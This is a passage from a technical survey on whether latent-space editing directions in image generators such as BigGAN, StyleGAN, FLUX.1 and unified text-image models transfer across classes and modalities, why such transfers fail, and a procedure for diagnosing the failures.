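| Large or small | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Near or far | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Red or blue | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Recovery values above 1 arise mostly because directions found with pictures in Emu3.5 and Liquid worked poorly even on pictures, which lowers the number that recovery divides by. UniAR is more informative because its own picture directions work well. In its middle layers, text directions recovered 84% of the effect on pictures, and picture directions recovered 74% of the effect on text.

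Recovery also compares steps of different lengths, because Zeng and colleagues chose a separate range of strengths for each setting, up to the point where outputs broke down. On pictures, this range was 1.5 times as wide for text directions as for picture directions in UniAR, and about three times as wide in the other two models. A borrowed direction can therefore have a weaker effect per unit of strength and still score well, just as a longer step makes up for a poor angle in the linear model of transfer.

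The angles between text and picture directions are large. In UniAR's middle layers, the cosine is between 0.14 and 0.60 for five of the concepts and about zero for size, distance and left–right. Yet text directions for size and distance reached a recovery above 0.8 in at least one range of layers in every model. This is possible because two directions can affect the same attribute even if they are perpendicular. For example, if the score depends equally on two coordinates, a step along either one changes it. Across concepts and layers, recovery tended to be better when the cosine was higher, but the overall rank correlation was only 0.38.

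Text and pictures occupy separate regions inside these models. In UniAR, the average happy picture is more than ten times closer to the average sad picture than to the average happy sentence. A separator fitted on one medium would therefore have its boundary in the wrong place for the other. Using differences within pairs avoids this problem because the offset between the two regions cancels, as it does between classes with different average codes.

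Some directions have an analogous effect in the other modality. A direction from formal to colloquial language changed the clothing and interiors in pictures. A direction for low image resolution made the model write shorter texts that mentioned blurriness. Both examples resemble the hair-length control that lengthened dogs' ears. They come from inspecting outputs rather than measuring success rates.

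The directions for left and right failed almost completely. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, picture directions didn't move objects in pictures either, so this was hardly a failure of transfer. Only UniAR's picture direction had a moderate effect on pictures, and the text direction could not reproduce it. BigGAN's directions for horizontal position worked on ten held-out classes. The procedure is the most likely reason for the difference. Zeng and colleagues average over all image tokens, which removes most of the information about where an object is, and then add the same vector everywhere. That suits attributes such as redness or dirt, but moving an object to the left requires different changes on the two sides of the picture. A vector in BigGAN's latent space can produce these changes because the first layer turns it into a grid of features.

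### The narrow-domain objection

Parihar and colleagues criticise methods that move codes through a latent space because they "remain restricted to narrow domains". They are referring to GANs and variational autoencoders, and for most of these the description is fair. A StyleGAN trained on faces can't draw a church, whatever direction one adds. BigGAN covers 1,000 classes, however, and several of its directions work on many of them. In text-to-image models the generator is no longer the limit, because it can draw almost any subject. What has stayed narrow is the range of subjects on which researchers find and test the directions:

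| Work | Direction found with | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Trained word directions | prompts about a man, a woman or a person | other words for people |
| Ye and colleagues | prompts about faces | faces |
| Garibi and colleagues | celebrity photographs | other faces, in 13 scenes |
| Konovalova and colleagues, nudity | 135 pairs of prompts about people | varied prompts written by users |
| Zeng and colleagues | 100 pairs per concept, with people, objects or scenes | 20 subjects per concept, in both media |

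For diffusion models, Parihar and colleagues raise a different objection, that text embeddings are not smooth enough for gradual control. When they tried to control the strength of an edit with an extra text token, the pictures changed abruptly. This version scored 1.47 on their measure of unevenness, where lower is better, while a version that adjusted the scaling and shifting of the text features inside the network scored 0.33. But a learned extra token differs from a vector added to an existing noun. Trained word directions change attributes such as age gradually over a moderate range, although large changes to the prompt's vectors can make the picture jump abruptly. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep steps short, but a weaker reason to reject linear directions in general.

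Their own solution is a small network that takes the written instruction and the desired strength as input. They trained it on about 64,000 sequences of gradually stronger edits. One model handles changes of style, material, shape and weather, and it produced smoother and stronger edits than Concept Sliders on 11 attributes. When they instead multiplied the relevant parameters by a constant, the edits varied, but not in step with the constant. For someone who only wants a slider, a trained network may now be the better tool, but a fixed vector is still quicker to make. SHIFT needs about eight minutes for a concept with 20 prompt pairs.

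Most of these directions are also averages over many subjects, which makes transfer easier for the same reason that pooling ten classes does in BigGAN. Tests of directions from a single subject are rare in text-to-image models. In one, researchers learned a change to the vector for "woman" from a single photograph and added it to the vector for "man". The man's lips, eyebrows and hair changed in a similar way, and the image still showed a man.

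The study by Zeng and colleagues includes part of a stronger test. Its picture pairs for age and emotion all show people, but its test prompts for age include a bicycle, and those for emotion include toys and figurines with faces. These subjects are held-out classes for the directions found with pictures. The published scores average the results for these subjects with those for people, so readers can't tell whether a direction that ages a person also ages a bicycle.

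## When the transfer fails

If a direction that ages people has no visible effect on a bicycle, the generator may draw only new bicycles, or it may represent rust and worn paint along another direction. The classifier that scores age may also be useless on bicycles. Each of these problems has a different remedy, and a failed edit alone doesn't show which one is the cause.

### The attribute hardly varies in the target class

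In the linear model, this is class C, where no direction could do much better than the borrowed one. The face controls for glasses and beards, which do nothing useful on dogs, are probably examples. One can test for this cause by scoring random pictures of the target class to see whether the scores vary, then fitting a direction on that class. If the new direction also fails, the borrowed one did not cause the failure.

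A generator can sometimes add an attribute to a class whose training photographs never showed it. BigGAN could add snow to a medina, although its training photographs showed no snowy medinas, and StyleGAN can turn faces green. In such cases there are no examples for fitting a separator on the target class, so a direction borrowed from another class may be the only one available. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) draws a similar distinction for text-to-image models, between the pictures a model can produce and those a user can steer it to.

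### Limits from the training photographs

More often, the attribute varies in the target class but over a narrower range. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, measured this in BigGAN without using a classifier. For each kind of edit, they looked for the direction w that minimises

E[L(G(z + αw), edit(G(z), α))]

Here edit(G(z), α) is the original picture after an ordinary zoom, shift or colour change of size α, and L measures the pixel difference between the two pictures. Each direction was trained on 20,000 codes and shared across all classes, so the experiment does not test transfer to held-out classes.

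The same direction had very different effects on different classes. A redness direction recoloured jellyfish, but goldfinches stayed yellow. Another colour direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red. Increasing brightness made erupting volcanoes dormant but only changed the Alps between night and day. The average visible change differed between the two classes in each pair, with t-statistics from 6.8 to 20.8 (values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance).

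Jahanian and colleagues suspected the training photographs, since nearly all fire engines in them are red. To check, they sampled 100 classes and computed two numbers for each: the standard deviation σ of the attribute in the photographs, and the difference Δμ between its averages after a large positive and a large negative step. Laptops, which appear at many sizes, had a wide zoom range, and robins had a narrow one. The correlations between σ and Δμ were:

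| Path through latent space | Brightness | Horizontal shift | Vertical shift | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Curved | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

All the trends are statistically significant, but on straight paths the spread of the photographs explains only 8% to 35% of the differences between classes. In the linear model, the standard deviation in class y is ‖b_y‖ and the range of the edit is 2α‖b_y‖ cos θ. If θ were the same for every class and the generator reproduced the spread of the photographs, the correlation would be 1. The correlations may therefore be low partly because θ differs between classes, although detector errors and edits that level off would also lower them.

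BigGAN as a whole also has limits. Objects usually sit in the middle of the picture, and the shift directions moved their most common position only within the range of 30% to 70% of the width or height. Image quality fell with vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels and with zooms of more than eightfold.

A small experiment with handwritten digits gives more direct evidence that the data cause such limits. When Jahanian and colleagues added shifted, zoomed and rotated digits to the training set, the edits came closer to their targets. They could not get the approach to work on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

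A long edit can also fail because the code leaves the region of ordinary codes. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues avoid this by moving the code along a circle, which keeps its length constant:

z(φ) = ‖z₀‖(u cos φ + v sin φ)

Here v is the edit direction and u is the unit vector along the part of z₀ perpendicular to v. The edit is strongest at φ = 90° and weakens beyond that. If the circular path works where the straight one fails, the straight step was too long. If the target class's own direction levels off at the same point as the borrowed one, the limit more likely comes from the training photographs.

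### The attribute varies along another direction

In class D of the linear model, a direction borrowed from another class fails, but one fitted on the target class works. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, though two studies of class-specific directions are relevant.

*Discovering Class-Specific GAN Controls for Semantic Image Synthesis* (Schönfeld, Borges and colleagues, 2023) presents Ctrl-SIS, a method for generators that receive a map of the picture in which every region is labelled with a class, such as "tree" or "building". The method learns five directions for each class and adds them to the latent code only within that class's regions. Training favours directions that differ in their effects, act consistently on different codes and leave other regions unchanged. One direction removes leaves from trees, and another covers mountains in snow.

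The researchers compared these with shared directions from GANSpace and SeFa and with random directions, all scaled to the same length. The middle column shows how much a method's edits of one region differ from one another. The last column shows how often people saw a meaningful difference only in that region.

| Directions | Difference between edits | Seen by people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.04 | 32.9 |
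| GANSpace | 0.03 | 29.1 |
| SeFa | 0.05 | 30.3 |
| Ctrl-SIS | 0.12 | 60.7 |

In this generator, the shared directions did about as well as random ones. In SPADE, another generator, GANSpace nearly matched Ctrl-SIS (0.08 against 0.09). These scores measure variety, not whether a particular attribute transfers. Schönfeld and colleagues did not apply the tree directions to buildings or report angles between classes. Their results show that class-specific training can find effects that shared directions miss, but an attribute could still have the same direction in every class. Schönfeld and colleagues also point out that the method can't find a direction for smiling, because the map already fixes the shape of the mouth.

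In the second study, *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compress recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques into 24 numbers, in four groups of six. They shifted one group at a time and used a diffusion model to draw the corresponding change. Shifting the first group, which they had trained with rotation angles, rotated every kind of object but turned faces and cars in opposite directions. Two groups trained without labels captured variation within categories. One mainly changed faces and strawberries, and the other mainly changed cars and tables. Wang and colleagues conclude that variation within a category runs along separate local directions.

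This result applies to image generators only by analogy, because the 24 numbers describe brain recordings, the diffusion model only illustrates them, and the evidence comes from a few starting pictures. Still, the opposite rotations suggest that a transfer test should record the sign of each change for each class. A measure that ignored the sign would count the cars as a successful transfer, and an average of the signed changes over faces and cars might show no effect.

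### Correlations from the source class

A borrowed direction can change the intended attribute but also cause unwanted changes. Based on the published cosines for PGGAN, 37% of the gender direction's squared length lies in the plane of the age and glasses directions, compared with less than 1% of the pose direction's.

In a class where gender, age and glasses aren't correlated, the age and glasses components of the gender direction would cause unrelated changes or take up part of the step without any useful effect. Gender should therefore transfer less cleanly than pose. This is a prediction, since no experiment seems to have measured the side effects of both directions on a held-out class.

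Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) report in *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs* that applying a glasses-removal edit to a face without glasses generally makes the person look younger. The edit has no glasses to remove, but it still changes age, which is correlated with glasses. A glasses direction might similarly change correlated attributes when transferred to another class that has no glasses.

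Geometric attributes can be correlated too. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues explain that in many datasets, small objects appear anywhere in the picture while large ones are always centred, so zooming in may also move the object to the middle. The problem persists in diffusion models. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) traces unwanted changes in face edits to overlapping directions and replaces the directions with a trained editing network. In extreme cases, an edit accidentally changes the class, as when AGE changes the number of petals on a flower.

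Refitting the source direction on balanced groups, as Doubinsky and colleagues did for faces, tests for this cause. If the side effects on the target class shrink, they came from correlations in the source class.

### Attributes that follow a curve

A fixed vector can also fail because the attribute doesn't change along a straight line. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) tested this in FLUX.1 with five ordered levels of each attribute, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They generated all five levels from the same starting noise and recorded what one block of the network added to the image features. Then they compared the three middle levels with a straight line from the first level to the last.

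The middle levels lay far from the line. For every attribute, their distance from the line was more than 0.4 times their distance from the first level, and typically more than 0.7 times. A ratio of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 44°.

Butt and colleagues therefore fitted a curve γ and a function e that estimates where on the curve the features x lie. An edit of size α adds

γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

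The added vector depends on the starting point. If γ is a straight line with direction w, it reduces to the usual αw. The table compares the two methods in FLUX.1-schnell, averaged over attributes except in the last row:

| Measure | Fixed vector | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| Match with the intended change (CLIP) | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| Cosine with the actual change in features | 0.37 | 0.55 |
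| The same cosine, hair curliness only | 0.20 | 0.88 |

With a fixed vector, hair stayed straight and then suddenly curled. Age lay closer to a straight line, so the fixed vector reached old age, though less gradually. The curve still leaves 47% of the variation in the features unexplained, compared with 62% for the straight line. Butt and colleagues do not report testing a curve from one subject on another, so it is unclear whether curves transfer better than vectors.

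GANs also show evidence of curvature. At any code in StyleGAN2's W space, one can compute the directions in which W varies most. In *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) found that these directions are similar at neighbouring codes and much less similar at distant ones, though still more alike than random directions. A direction found in one region should therefore work partly in another, but this evidence is indirect because the comparison doesn't involve named attributes. In one example, moving a face straight along an "old" direction only added wrinkles before the picture broke down, while a path that followed the local directions produced more varied and realistic ageing.

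*Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing* (Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues, 2021) makes curved edits by training a small network to set the direction of movement at each point in W. People preferred these edits to InterFaceGAN's linear ones by 34 percentage points on faces and 47 on outdoor scenes. Linear edits for lush vegetation tended to make a scene greener without adding trees or grass.

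The researchers also trained a straight direction with the same objective as the curve. The curve's lead over this direction fell to 10 points on faces but was 48 points on scenes, so most of its advantage on faces came from the training objective. Curvature seems to matter more for scenes, but the scene generator covers 48 kinds of scene without labels. A curved edit can move in a different direction in each part of latent space, so it may also be compensating for differences between classes.

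Chen and colleagues' gradient method uses a small classifier to recompute the direction at each step. It changed gender without changing the other three measured attributes in 69% of cases, compared with 59% for InterFaceGAN. For age the figures were 61% and 56%, and for smiles 93% and 90%. The method also leaves out coordinates that strongly affect other attributes, so some of this gain may not come from curvature.

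In BigGAN, Jahanian and colleagues found that zooming along a straight path fell short of the target size but produced more realistic images than zooming along a curved one.

Fitting two directions within the target class, one from low to medium values of the attribute and one from medium to high, tests for curvature. If the directions differ by more than sampling noise, no single vector will fit the whole range, even one fitted in the target class.

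### Errors in the measurement

A scorer trained on the source class returns a number for any picture, even when the number is meaningless, such as a lipstick score for a dog. Jahanian and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring zoom and shift only on classes that their object detector recognises, so their results don't cover other classes. When they zoomed StyleGAN faces, they plotted a size of zero wherever the detector found no face. A face too large for the detector would therefore look like a failed zoom.

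Measures of quality and identity have the opposite weakness, because an edit that does nothing scores well on them. In the study by Khrulkov and colleagues, InterFaceGAN led by 20 points on preserving the identity of scenes, apparently because it often made no visible change. In the Ctrl-SIS experiment, pictures edited with GANSpace and SeFa had an FID of 28.1, slightly better than the 28.6 of unedited pictures. The stronger Ctrl-SIS edits had a worse FID of 30.9. Such measures are useful only alongside evidence that the attribute changed.

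### A diagnostic procedure

Most of these causes can be separated by fitting a second direction on the target class and comparing it with the borrowed one:

1. Ask people to label a few hundred pictures of the target class, and check that the scorer agrees with them.
2. Score random pictures of both classes to see how much the attribute varies in each.
3. Fit a direction on each class with the same method and number of codes, balancing other attributes in the same way. The method matters, as Garibi and colleagues found with SVM normals and differences of means.
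4. Repeat both fits with new codes, and call the cosine between the two directions from the same class r. Divide the cosine between the source and target directions by √(r_source · r_target) to correct for sampling noise.
5. Edit the same new target codes with the borrowed direction, the target's own direction and about 100 random directions of equal length. Use several step sizes in both directions, and score other attributes as well.

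The correction in step 4 can be large. If r is 0.56, as estimated earlier for 1,000 codes per class, a measured cosine of 0.45 between classes suggests a true cosine of about 0.80, or an angle of 37°.

In the linear model, the ratio of the borrowed direction's effect to that of the target's own direction should be close to the corrected cosine. If the two numbers differ much, curvature or the scorer may be the cause. In W and in the internal features of text-to-image models, where codes are spread unevenly, the measured effects are more reliable than the angle between the directions.

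| Borrowed direction | Target's own direction | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No better than random | No better than random | The attribute hardly varies, or the scorer is invalid |
| Levels off early | Levels off at the same point | Limits of the training photographs |
| Weak or reversed | Works | The attribute has another direction in the target class |
| Works, with side effects | Works cleanly | Correlations from the source class |
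| Works only for short steps | Works only for short steps | A curved path, or codes outside the ordinary region |

A transfer can fail for several reasons at once. If a borrowed direction is weak and also has side effects, balancing the source examples first makes sense, because removing the correlated attributes may also bring the direction closer to the target class's own direction.
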